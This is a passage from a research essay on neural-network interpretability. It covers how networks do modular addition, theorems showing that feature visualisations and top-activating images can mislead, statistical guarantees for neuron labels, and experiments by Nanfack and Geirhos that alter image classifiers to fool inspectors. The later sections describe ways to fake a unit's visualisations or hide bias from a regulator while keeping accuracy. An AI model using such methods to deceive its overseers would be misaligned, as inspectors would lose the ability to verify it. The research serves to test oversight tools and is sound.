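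The doubt that Nanfack and colleagues raise about pictures gives no reason to distrust this interpretation. If an owner retrained the network so that different pairs produced a unit's highest activations, someone who looked only at the top ten pairs might be fooled, but someone with the whole grid would also see the other 12,759. The ablations don't depend on labels, because removing the ten combinations ruins the network whatever anyone calls them.

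Nanda and colleagues also do not argue that linking neurons makes their interpretation robust. Their "robustness experiments" were about training. Networks with p = 109 behaved like the main one, those with p = 53 needed stronger weight decay before they generalised, and those with p = 401 learned the general solution without delay. They did not try to alter a network to mislead an inspector.

### A different way to add

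Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks can do modular addition differently. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had its attention fixed to give the two embeddings equal weight. Both networks solved the task. Zhong and colleagues use the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. They concluded that the network with fixed attention used a different algorithm, which they call the "Pizza".

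The Clock has to multiply waves, as in cos(wa) cos(wb). Ordinary attention can help because its proportions depend on the inputs. Fixed attention can only add the embeddings, so the Pizza uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle.

With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (4, 5), (3, 6) and (0, 2) all have the answer 2. Their midpoints are (−0.56, −0.70), (−0.14, −0.17) and (0.39, 0.49), which all lie on one straight line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, so finding the right line gives the sum. The third midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre from the other two, so the network has to treat opposite points as equivalent. It can do this by taking absolute values, which are easy to make from ReLU units. The resulting score for an answer c is:

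|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The second is the Clock's score. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 4 + 5 and 3 + 6, whereas the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 and only 0.22 for 3 + 6. Adding a second frequency, k = 2, helps again, giving the right answer to 3 + 6 a score of 1.12 and the nearest wrong answers 0.36.

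Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. The score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, but mostly didn't in the other network. They then reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, which represents one frequency. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

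A formula can therefore account for three quarters of the variation and still describe the wrong algorithm. This makes the earlier study's 95% fit for its main network more reassuring than its fits of 64% to 74% for some of the variants, though the comparison is rough because Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention between fixed and ordinary. Across these networks, the algorithm changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention became more flexible, and wider networks required more flexibility for the change to occur. Ordinary attention didn't always produce the Clock, since after several tries with a much wider network, the researchers found one that had ordinary attention and used the Pizza. Early in training, another network showed a Pizza-like pattern that gradually disappeared.

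Many networks fitted neither description. Among the transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer had embeddings that passed a strict test of circularity, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these networks for later.

An explanation that is faithful to one of these networks may be false of another that gives the same answers, as with the two-unit adding network before and after its edit. An inspector therefore can't assume that an old explanation still applies to a retrained network just because the network performs as before.

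### Attempts to unify the explanations

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy. The paper compares this strategy to the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 5 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 and a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

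The scores for 3 + 6 show how a network could do something similar with waves. With k = 1, the answers 1, 2 and 3 have positive scores, and with k = 2, the answers 2, 5 and 6 do. Only 2 is in both groups. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the network combines the results.

The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove a formula for this number. When p = 113, four random frequencies are enough to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of its own score. Making p ten times larger raises the number only to six. In their experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned grew about this slowly.

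McCracken and colleagues found that most first-layer units in both kinds of transformer, and in simpler networks without attention, compute a wave in a plus a wave in b before the ReLU step. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that units compute products of waves, but they fitted their formulas to activations after the ReLU step, which distorts the waves and can introduce such products. The two descriptions may therefore be compatible, although the newer one attributes more of the computation to the units and less to attention.

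In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, many of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped each network's first-layer units by frequency and analyzed each group as a whole. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in each group, and in both networks the activations formed the disc expected from adding points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

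That conclusion may be too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neither of the measures Zhong and colleagues had designed could always separate the two kinds of network. But in their own tables, they rate the difference on one of the measures as "very strong". That measure compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The networks could well share a geometry in the first layer and still differ in how much they rely on products of waves.

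One of their tests uses activation maximisation. Across hundreds of trained networks, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each unit most. In both kinds of transformer, after adjusting for frequency, these pairs clustered where a and b were close together. The highest activation is informative here because the researchers already had good evidence that each unit computes a wave of a known shape, so the position of the peak determines the rest of the wave. Nobody has a comparable formula for a unit that responds to dog heads. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with an average position over all pairs.

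Researchers still broadly agree that these networks represent numbers as waves, use a handful of frequencies, and combine them so that the right answer gets the highest score. They disagree about how the networks combine them. The description "several frequencies narrow down the answer" is true of more networks than "the network finds a midpoint", but it is less specific about what the weights in any one network do.

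Work from 2026 has looked more at how training produces the waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) accepts the ablations as strong evidence that the waves matter, but argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training produces them.

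*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) covers networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that they never learned to add. Their weights still contained waves with roughly the right relationships between them. The researchers extracted the positions of these waves and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8% accuracy, while the originals scored 0.40%. An algorithm reconstructed from a network's weights can therefore work very well even when the network itself does not. The hand-built curve detectors had a similar weakness as evidence, and ablating the original network is a good way to guard against it.

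### What carries over to other networks

The wave algorithm also appears outside transformers that read numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating network on sums presented as pictures and found that the network encodes the images as periodic features, which it combines using the same trigonometric identities.

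Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by writing it as a formula precise enough to replace part of the network, then measuring how the replacement affected performance. Researchers can attempt the same test on any network for which they have a precise enough explanation. The hand-built curve detectors were a partly successful attempt of this kind.

Other advantages of the toy task are harder to reproduce. Mathematicians already understood modular addition, so the researchers could recognise the identities. Most units dealt with a single frequency, whereas many units in image classifiers are polysemantic. One circuit did the whole task, yet the analysis still took a lot of manual work. Zhong and colleagues also expect that applying their methods to networks used in practice will take much more work.

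Nanda and colleagues are unsure how far the approach will scale. They think it relatively plausible that researchers will recover only parts of the mechanisms in large models and interpret those parts by comparison with smaller models.

The ability to check every possible input is probably the biggest advantage an inspector loses in moving from this network to an image classifier. The network has only 12,769 input pairs, so an inspector can check every answer and every unit's activation, and an owner has no unusual input on which to hide anything. With an image classifier, the inspector sees only a sample of the possible images.

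## What a neuron's strongest response can and cannot tell

An inspector who cannot look at every image usually looks at the ones that activate a unit most. Suppose that x, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much fur an image contains, and that two units respond to it. Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and both increase throughout. The "late" unit rises slowly to 0.01 at x = 0.99 and then steeply to 1, while the "early" unit rises steeply to 0.99 at x = 0.01 and then slowly to 1.

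| Amount of fur, x | Late unit | Early unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Activation maximisation produces an image full of fur for both the early unit and the late unit. But the late unit barely responds to fur unless the image contains little else, while the early unit responds strongly to a trace of it. Someone who has seen only the strongest response can't tell the two units apart.

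### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove theorems about this problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisations without changing its behaviour on relevant test data. This is a lack of stability, which they demonstrate by altering networks. But the formula they give with the definition describes a different failure, in which two units have the same visualisations but behave differently. This is a lack of faithfulness, and it is the failure the theorems address.

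In the theory, the user knows four facts about a unit f: the input with the lowest activation, the input with the highest, and the activation at each. Users often know less in practice, because real searches often miss the maximum. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) shows that the usual search can fail even when the function is the sum of the ReLUs of all the pixels. A pixel that starts out negative has no effect on the sum, so the search leaves it unchanged.

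A *decoder* is any way of turning the four facts into a prediction of f(x) for every input x. It could be a person's judgement or a computer program. Understanding a unit should at least help someone predict how it will respond to a new image.

One decoder is always available. It ignores the pictures and predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, whatever the input. Since the true activation lies somewhere between the two, the prediction is wrong by at most half the range:

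|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

This is Proposition 1. For the fur units, it means predicting 0.5 every time and never being wrong by more than 0.5.

Theorem 1 shows that no decoder can guarantee a largest error below half the range. For any decoder and any unit f, another unit f′ has the same four facts, and the decoder's largest error on f′ is at least half the range.

To prove it, Geirhos and colleagues construct two units that differ at the point halfway between the lowest and highest inputs. One stays at its minimum until halfway and then rises to its maximum. The other reaches its maximum by halfway and then stays there. The decoder receives the same four facts about both units, so it has to make the same prediction for both. If the units' responses range from 0 to 1, any prediction for the halfway point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A prediction of 0.3,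 for example, is wrong by 0.3 for the first unit and by 0.7 for the second.

These units have flat stretches, so many inputs tie for the highest activation. The late and early units have no such ties and give almost the same result. Their activations differ by about 0.99 at x = 0.5, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least 0.495 for one of them. Moving the bends closer to the ends brings this minimum error arbitrarily close to 0.5.

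Theorem 2 also rules out doing better on the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. At the halfway point the two constructed units are at opposite extremes, so either answer from the decoder is wrong for one of them. The late and early units are on opposite sides of 0.5 for about 99% of the values of x.

### How much one has to know already

The theorems would be less troubling if they depended on strange functions that no real unit computes, so Geirhos and colleagues asked whether the decoder can succeed when the user also knows something about the kind of function. A "no" in their results means that for essentially any unit of that kind, another of the same kind has the same extremes and defeats the decoder.

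| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its activation, even roughly? | Can the user tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network that fits its training data as well as possible | No | No |
| It never changes faster than a known rate L (Lipschitz) | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
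| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| Its graph never bends downwards (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is affine and has one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Knowing that the unit belongs to a network doesn't help, because a large enough ReLU network can reproduce any function made of straight pieces, including the ones in the proof. It also doesn't help to know that the network is well trained, because for each of those functions Geirhos and colleagues describe training data for which that function is the best fit.

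Convexity is a more promising assumption, since a convex graph can never rise above the straight line between its extremes, but it still allows large errors. Suppose two neurons each take one input from 0 to 1, and one computes ReLU(x) while the other computes ReLU(100x − 99). Both are convex, with a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.99, the first gives 0.99 and the second gives 0. A prediction based only on the extremes would be the same for both neurons, so it must be wrong by almost half the range for at least one of them. Geirhos and colleagues prove only that the worst error for convex functions is at least a quarter of the range.

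A limit on how fast the unit's activation can change is more useful, if the limit is strict. Suppose the activation rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If its slope can't exceed 1, the graph must be a straight line, so the user knows the activation at every input in between. With a limit of 1.5, the activation at x = 0.5 must be between 0.25 and 0.75, and the user can tell whether the activation is closer to 0 or 1 for two thirds of the inputs. With a limit of 2 or more, the units from the proof are possible again and the guarantee disappears. Curve units in InceptionV1 are unlikely to meet a strict limit, because they are so sensitive to barely visible changes.

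The result for weighted sums is surprising because they are so simple. When each input ranges from 0 to 10, the neuron with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 has a highest total before the ReLU step of 19, at (10, 0), and a lowest of −11, at (0, 10). A neuron with weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of 9 has the same extremes at the same inputs. At (10, 10), however, the first neuron's total is 9 and the second's is −1, so only the first fires.

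The maximum still shows which input excites the neuron and which inhibits it, though not how strongly. Geirhos and colleagues point out that if the search limits the length of the input vector, instead of each input separately, the vector that maximizes the response is proportional to the weights, so it would distinguish weights (2, −1) from (1, −2). This works only for weighted sums, and few units in a deep network compute a weighted sum of pixels.

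Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the table's list of function types is incomplete. It omits, for example, the waves in the modular addition networks, where the position of the peak was enough to determine the rest of the wave.

### Looking at more images

Geirhos and colleagues argue that looking at the top ten or top hundred images instead of one does not solve the problem, because two simple functions can share their ten highest points and still behave very differently elsewhere, even quite close to those points.

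A neuron's top-activating images set an upper limit on its activation for every other image in the dataset. If activations range from 0 to 1 and the ten highest run from 1 down to 0.9, every other image must be at 0.9 or below. A user can then predict 0.45 for the rest and be wrong by at most 0.45, compared with 0.5 without the top images. Showing more top images lowers the limit only to the activation of the last one shown, and the user still doesn't know the order or size of the activations below it.

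The late and early units both always increase with x, so they rank any set of images in the same order. Their top ten activating images are identical, as are their top hundred, and their rank correlation across the whole dataset would be 1. To tell the units apart, an inspector has to look at the activation values themselves.

How much this matters in practice depends on what units do when only moderately active. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each unit to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then calculated what share of the total change came from the photographs that activated the unit most.

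| Photographs included | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 1.522% |
| Top 1,000 | 10.22% |
| Top 5,000 | 31.42% |
| Top 25,000 | 77.46% |

The top 15 photographs matter more than average, since they make up only 0.03% of the dataset. But they account for very little of what the unit does, and some automatic labelling methods use only these photographs. The percentages are rough, because the calculation adds up the size of every change, so thousands of tiny effects can outweigh a few large ones, and because setting a unit to zero may give later layers unfamiliar inputs. Still, neither problem easily explains such a large gap.

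A unit can respond to different things at different levels of activation. One unit that Oikarinen and Weng examined responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the images that activate it most would call it a snow detector and miss its response to the animals.

### The worst-case objection

The theorems show that a misleading twin exists for each unit, but not that training ever produces one or that a person's guess about a typical unit is usually wrong.

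Almost any finite evidence about a network has the same weakness. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that no finite set of test inputs can identify every ReLU network. Suppose that someone tests a network at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three hidden units can produce a small bump between two test points:

ReLU(x − 0.10) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.15) + ReLU(x − 0.20)

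This bump is zero everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.20, so adding it to the network's output changes none of the test results. A narrower bump will fit between any larger number of test points. Few people would conclude from this that testing is useless, so a worst-case theorem alone isn't a reason to give up on feature visualisation.

A random sample of inputs is better evidence about a whole function than the inputs that produce its strongest responses. Sarangi and colleagues also prove that if two ReLU networks agree on enough randomly chosen inputs, they are very likely to be close on average across all inputs of that kind. Ten random values of x would almost certainly distinguish the late unit from the early one, because any value between 0.01 and 0.99 is enough. The top ten images would not distinguish them, and neither would the top hundred, because collecting more images doesn't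 correct for how people select them.

The random-sample guarantee requires many samples. The number grows in proportion to Lq ln(q), where L is the number of layers and q is the number of parameters (weights and biases). If the user can also read the activations of hidden units, the factor L drops out. Even then, q ln(q) is about 430 million for a network with 25 million parameters, and this must still be multiplied by a constant that depends on the precision required.

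In reply to the worst-case objection, Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions that networks could easily learn in ordinary training, and that each can be varied to give a family of others. But they don't know how often training produces such functions. Finding out, they write, would require a detailed theory of which networks training on realistic data produces, and they leave this as an open problem.

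They also discuss experiments in which people used visualisations to predict which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly, and did better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because a person's guesses can happen to suit a particular unit. But nobody currently knows how to tell in advance whether the guesses will work for a given unit.

If simple functions are easier to recover from their extremes, people might also find simpler units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in InceptionV1 that had scores from human experiments. They started with each unit's 20 top-activating photographs, adjusted each one to increase the activation, and measured how sharply the direction of adjustment turned from one step to the next. For a perfectly linear unit, the direction would never turn.

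Units with smaller turns tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a Spearman correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and interpretability score. But this held only for the first few of 512 steps and weakened over longer paths. A second measure, the distance between the image's path and a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary. The result is weak because they tested two measures over many path lengths, and only one measure showed a clear effect, on the shortest paths.

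For an ordinary trained network, the theorems rule out a guarantee that feature visualisations won't mislead, but they don't establish how often the visualisations do. An owner who wants to mislead the inspector can search for the twin rather than rely on training to produce it by chance, so a worst-case analysis is sensible here. It still doesn't prove that the owner can find such a twin for every unit while keeping the network's performance; that needs to be tested experimentally.

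### Whether knowing the weights helps

The theorems do not apply to someone who knows the weights. Their decoder receives four facts about a unit and perhaps the type of function, but never the function itself. The table's neural network row covers a user who knows that the unit belongs to some network but does not have its weights.

With the weights, the fur units are easy to tell apart. Writing c for 99 − 1/99, or about 98.99, they are:

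Late unit: x/99 + c × ReLU(x − 0.99)

Early unit: 99x − c × ReLU(x − 0.01)

At x = 0.5, the first formula gives 0.5/99, or about 0.005. The second gives 49.5 − 98.99 × 0.49, or about 0.995. The weights determine the activation on every input, including untested ones.

The claim that interpretations are robust because they link the functions of neurons has some merit. Circuit analysis uses information that activation maximisation discards, and the studies of curve units and modular addition both used this information.

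But the weights of one layer describe a unit only in terms of the units before it. Suppose the wheel unit to which our earlier neuron gives a weight of 2 behaves like either the late or the early unit, with x now measuring how much of a wheel is visible. The same picture of a complete wheel produces its strongest response in both cases. When half a wheel is visible, though, it adds 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 to the neuron's total if it behaves like the late unit, and 2 × 0.995 = 1.99 if it behaves like the early one. Someone who has read the weight correctly and labelled the wheel unit from its visualisation still can't tell whether the neuron will respond to a half-hidden car.

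The inspector can avoid this by following the weights all the way back to the pixels. The weights then provide the answer, and the visualisation adds no information. It does provide a short description that a person can understand, unlike a formula with millions of terms. But the inspector needs some way to check that the description fits the formula, and the theorems show that the unit's extremes are not enough for that.

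Geirhos and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They write that feature visualisation can be guaranteed reliable only if people already know a lot about the network, and they recommend using it to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### Guarantees for neuron labels

In December 2025, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng published a more optimistic result in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out conditions under which a unit's label comes with a guarantee. They require the label to match the unit well on average, whereas Geirhos and colleagues require it to predict the unit's activation on every input. They also use more evidence, a random sample of images instead of two extremes.

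They start from the idea that labelling a unit resembles machine learning in reverse. Training a network means finding one that matches human labels, whereas labelling starts with part of a network and looks for a human concept to match it. They could therefore use standard results about how well a score on a sample predicts the score on everything else.

The method needs a list C of candidate concepts, such as "cat" or "signage", and a measure of similarity, sim(f, c), between a unit f and a concept c. One such measure is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit is active exactly when the concept is present. Nobody can calculate the true similarity over all possible images, so researchers estimate it on a sample and choose the concept ĉ with the highest estimate. Call the concept with the highest true similarity c*. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

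sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r

Here r is the largest error one should expect in any of the estimates. The chosen concept's estimate may be too high by r while the best concept's is too low by r, and this is why r counts twice. For accuracy on n images,

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

where |C| is the number of candidates. More candidates mean more chances for one of them to look good by luck, so r grows with the length of the list, but only slowly. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023. One can then be 95% sure that the chosen concept's accuracy is within 0.046 of the best on the list.

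The guarantee holds for any unit, whether convex, jagged or polysemantic, as long as the images are a random sample and the list of candidate labels is finite. If the unit responds to something that isn't on the list, the method will still return the best label available, which may be a poor one.

Yan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, where they knew the true similarities. In each of 1,000 runs, they generated 1,000 candidate concepts, picked the one that scored best on a sample, and measured how far it fell short of the true best. As predicted, the error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of images, so halving the error takes four times as many images. They also labelled units in ResNet-50 using between 100 and 50,000 photographs. One unit was labelled "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", depending on the number of photographs.

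### Choosing a measure of similarity

In the simulations, accuracy stabilized faster than any other measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a label is right. Suppose a unit is active on 5% of images and a concept is present in 1%, with no overlap. The unit is inactive and the concept absent in the other 94%, so this wrong label has an accuracy of 94%.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures for problems of this kind. They took units with a known concept and either deleted half of the concept's labels at random or added an equal number of false ones. A sensible measure should give a lower score after either change. Accuracy, one of the measures, fell noticeably for only 24% of units after the deletions and 70% after the additions. Five measures passed both tests, including intersection over union, which is the number of images where the unit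 is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

One of the failures was the common practice of showing people a unit's top-activating images and asking whether a label fits them. The score from this test never fell when the researchers added false labels. In their example, a unit that responds to pets is shown two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active on the first three. The label "animal" fits all three active images, so it gets the same perfect score as "pet". Intersection over union gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0.5, because it also counts the animals that didn't activate the unit. Top-activating images can't show that a label is too broad, for the same reason that they can't distinguish the late unit from the early one.

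The guarantee is weaker for intersection over union. This score ignores images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, so n in the formula becomes the number of remaining images. If a unit is active on 5% of 10,000 images and the concept adds few others, about 500 count, r is about 0.10, and the chosen label may score 0.21 below the best. The guarantee is weaker still for a measure that counts only images containing the concept. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, only ten of the 10,000 images count and r is about 0.73, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Yan and colleagues suggest collecting data until there are enough relevant images.

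### Whether labels change with the data

Yan and colleagues also examined whether a unit keeps its label when the images change. They made 100 new datasets by picking images at random from the original, allowing repeats, and labelled the unit on each using two methods. Network Dissection compares where a unit is active with image regions that people have labelled. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and captions to judge which words fit the unit's activity.

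| Network | Network Dissection: share of runs giving the commonest label | CLIP-Dissect: share of runs giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

A label from a single run can therefore depend heavily on which images were sampled, and neither method is consistently more stable. Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels, starting with the most common and adding more until the set covers, say, 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, covering 90% of runs required about two labels on average for Network Dissection and three for CLIP-Dissect.

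They prove a lower limit on the probability that such a set contains the right concept, provided that the concept is on the list and beats every other candidate by a clear margin. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the images in one original dataset, so if that dataset is unrepresentative, every run is affected. A label that passes this test is stable under changes to the data, but the test doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the network.

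### Labels for an altered network

The main guarantee assumes nothing about the unit, so it also holds for one that an owner has altered to mislead. Yan and colleagues don't discuss this advantage for an inspector. But the owner must not know which images the inspector will use. If the owner has already adjusted the network to look good on a public dataset, such as the ImageNet validation photographs, that dataset isn't the random sample the guarantee requires. The inspector needs fresh images, drawn after the owner has handed over the network.

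Even then, the guarantee covers only average behavior. If a unit behaves differently on one image in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no such image, and the label will still score well.

The guarantee also covers only what the similarity measure captures. In the simulations, Yan and colleagues count a unit as active on the 5% of images with the highest activations. If the amount of fur, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the late and early units both count as active whenever x is above 0.95. They would get the same label with the same guarantee, although they differ by 0.99 on nearly every image. Measures that use the activations themselves, such as ordinary correlation, can avoid this problem. Yan and colleagues found in experiments that the errors of most such measures also shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but did not derive a formula for the error.

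## Experiments that alter what single neurons appear to detect

A misleading version of a unit is useful to the model's owner only if the rest of the network still works. Several research groups have tried to build working networks with misleading units by altering image classifiers. Some changed which photographs activate a unit most, and others changed the unit's synthetic visualisations.

### Replacing the top images of a whole layer

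Nanfack and colleagues worked mainly with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. They first trained the network a little further so that one unit stopped responding to the images that had activated it most, while keeping the network's predictions close to the originals. Other photographs then activated the unit most, and accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points.

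This is less impressive than it sounds, because deleting a unit lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only 0.2 points. The network's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether any one unit still works as before. Nanfack and colleagues then altered every unit in a layer at once. A model's owner can't do that by switching the units off, because the later layers would receive no input.

They compared each unit before and after using Kendall's rank correlation on a large set of ImageNet photographs. They also measured how much the content of the top images had changed, using CLIP, the model behind CLIP-Dissect, to judge how similar two images are:

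content change = (a − b) / c

Here a is the average similarity of the old top images to one another, b is their average similarity to the new top images, and c is their average similarity to the top images of other units. If a is 0.75 and both b and c are 0.60, the content change is 0.25, and the new images are only as similar to the old ones as other units' top images are. As a baseline, they trained AlexNet further without trying to change any unit's top images.

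| What they altered | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Content change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (further training only, measured in conv5) | 56.5% | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| conv1 | 56.1% | 0.682 | 0.043 |
| conv2 | 56.3% | 0.612 | 0.056 |
| conv3 | 56.1% | 0.573 | 0.127 |
| conv4 | 56.2% | 0.548 | 0.205 |
| conv5 | 56.2% | 0.530 | 0.249 |

For the conv5 units that Nanfack and colleagues display, new photographs replaced nearly all of the top five images. One unit's top images changed from mostly terriers to mostly barrels. Another's included mosques and a cocktail shaker before the change, and binoculars and a tripod after it. The result was similar in EfficientNet, a newer classifier, where the average rank correlation was 0.503 and the content change was 0.262.

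The earliest layers were harder to alter. Their units respond to colours, edges and textures, and the new top images mostly showed the same sort of thing as the old ones. Nanfack and colleagues suggest that this is because an early layer has few or no weights before it to adjust, and because its units must together extract the basic information that every later layer needs.

The alteration was also weaker on ImageNet's validation set, which Nanfack and colleagues had kept out of the training. They checked ten randomly chosen conv5 units, and every unit lost at least one of its original top five photographs, but only some lost all five.

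In a more targeted experiment, they tried to make goldfish appear among the top images of every unit in conv5. Accuracy was 56.3% and the average rank correlation was 0.654. Eight of ten randomly chosen units had at least one goldfish in their top five images. The change also appeared in validation photographs, where all ten units in another random selection had at least one.

### Whether the functions moved elsewhere

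An owner could pass these tests by shuffling the units. If units 5 and 12 swapped functions, both would have new top images, but an inspector who looked at the whole layer would find the same detectors as before.

To check for this, Nanfack and colleagues took each original unit and found the most similar *other* unit in the altered network. They divided that similarity by the unit's similarity to its closest other unit in the original network. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the unit's function had moved to another unit. When similarity was judged by image content, the average ratio was 0.963 in conv5 and below 1 in every layer.

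Unit 193 shows why the division was needed. In the original network, unit 90 already resembled unit 193. After the alteration, unit 163's top images resembled unit 193's original ones about as closely, giving a ratio of 0.991, so the resemblance is little evidence that what unit 193 detected had moved to unit 163.

Repeating the check with rank correlations gave figures that are harder to interpret. Conv5 scored 0.048 after the alteration and 0.058 after ordinary further training. If these were ratios, the second figure should be about 1, since that training changed almost nothing. Still, the alteration didn't raise the score.

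Both checks compare one unit with one other unit, so they would miss a function that had spread over several. This could have happened, since even an unaltered InceptionV1 spreads its information about cars over several units. Conv5 evidently still passes on what the later layers need to classify images, so that information must be somewhere in the layer. Nanfack and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may be imperfect.

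The synthetic visualisations hardly changed. One unit's synthetic image still looked like a cat detector's after most of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly had been replaced by photographs of goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues had not tried to change the synthetic images, so they warn against concluding that these are harder to manipulate.

### Units that look fairer

Nanfack and colleagues also simulated their scenario of a company that hides an unfair model from a regulator. They chose 200 units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer whose automatically generated descriptions mentioned people, faces or skin. They trained the network further so that these units would respond more similarly to photographs labelled as showing a male person and to other photographs. They tried to keep the network's predictions the same, but did not try to keep its decisions unfair.

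The balance of each unit's top images was measured as the number from the smaller group divided by the number from the larger. For example, six images from one group and 24 from the other give a balance of 0.25. After the alteration, fewer units had a low balance and more had a high one. The balance of one unit's top 30 images almost doubled.

The network's decisions changed much less. Nanfack and colleagues measured how much the groups differed in how often the network predicted a class, first over all photographs and then over only those that actually showed that class.

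| Class | Gap over all photographs, before and after | Gap over photographs of that class, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball player | 3.38 → 3.14 | 76.92 → 73.07 |
| Bridegroom | 2.67 → 1.90 | 12.34 → 12.34 |
| Scuba diver | 0.28 → 0.24 | 5.26 → 5.26 |

Nanfack and colleagues describe the differences as at most 1% in the first column and 4% in the second. Those figures are correct in percentage points, but the bridegroom gap over all photographs shrank by 29% of its original size. The numbers of photographs also seem small. The two baseball figures in the last column match 20 and then 19 out of 26, so the whole change may come from one photograph. The results suggest that the outputs stayed about as biased, but not that the bias was exactly preserved.

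### Changing the synthetic visualisations

Geirhos and colleagues altered the synthetic visualisations of InceptionV1's output units by adding circuitry that treats photographs and synthetic images differently. A unit for feathers, for example, still responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic visualisation shows a doughnut. They could also give each output unit the visualisation of a different class, or make the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

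In ResNet-50, they altered a hidden layer instead. All 512 of its units came to have nearly identical synthetic visualisations, and accuracy did not change. They also compared the altered and original networks on two further sets of photographs, one containing only things outside ImageNet's categories. The altered ResNet-50 gave the same prediction as the original for all 15,878 photographs, and the altered InceptionV1 did so for 99.5% of the first set and 98.6% of the second.

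Their theory suggests that visualisations should be more reliable when a unit's activation cannot change quickly. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples come closer to meeting that condition, so Geirhos and colleagues tried the ResNet-50 alteration on one. The alteration also worked on this network, and accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

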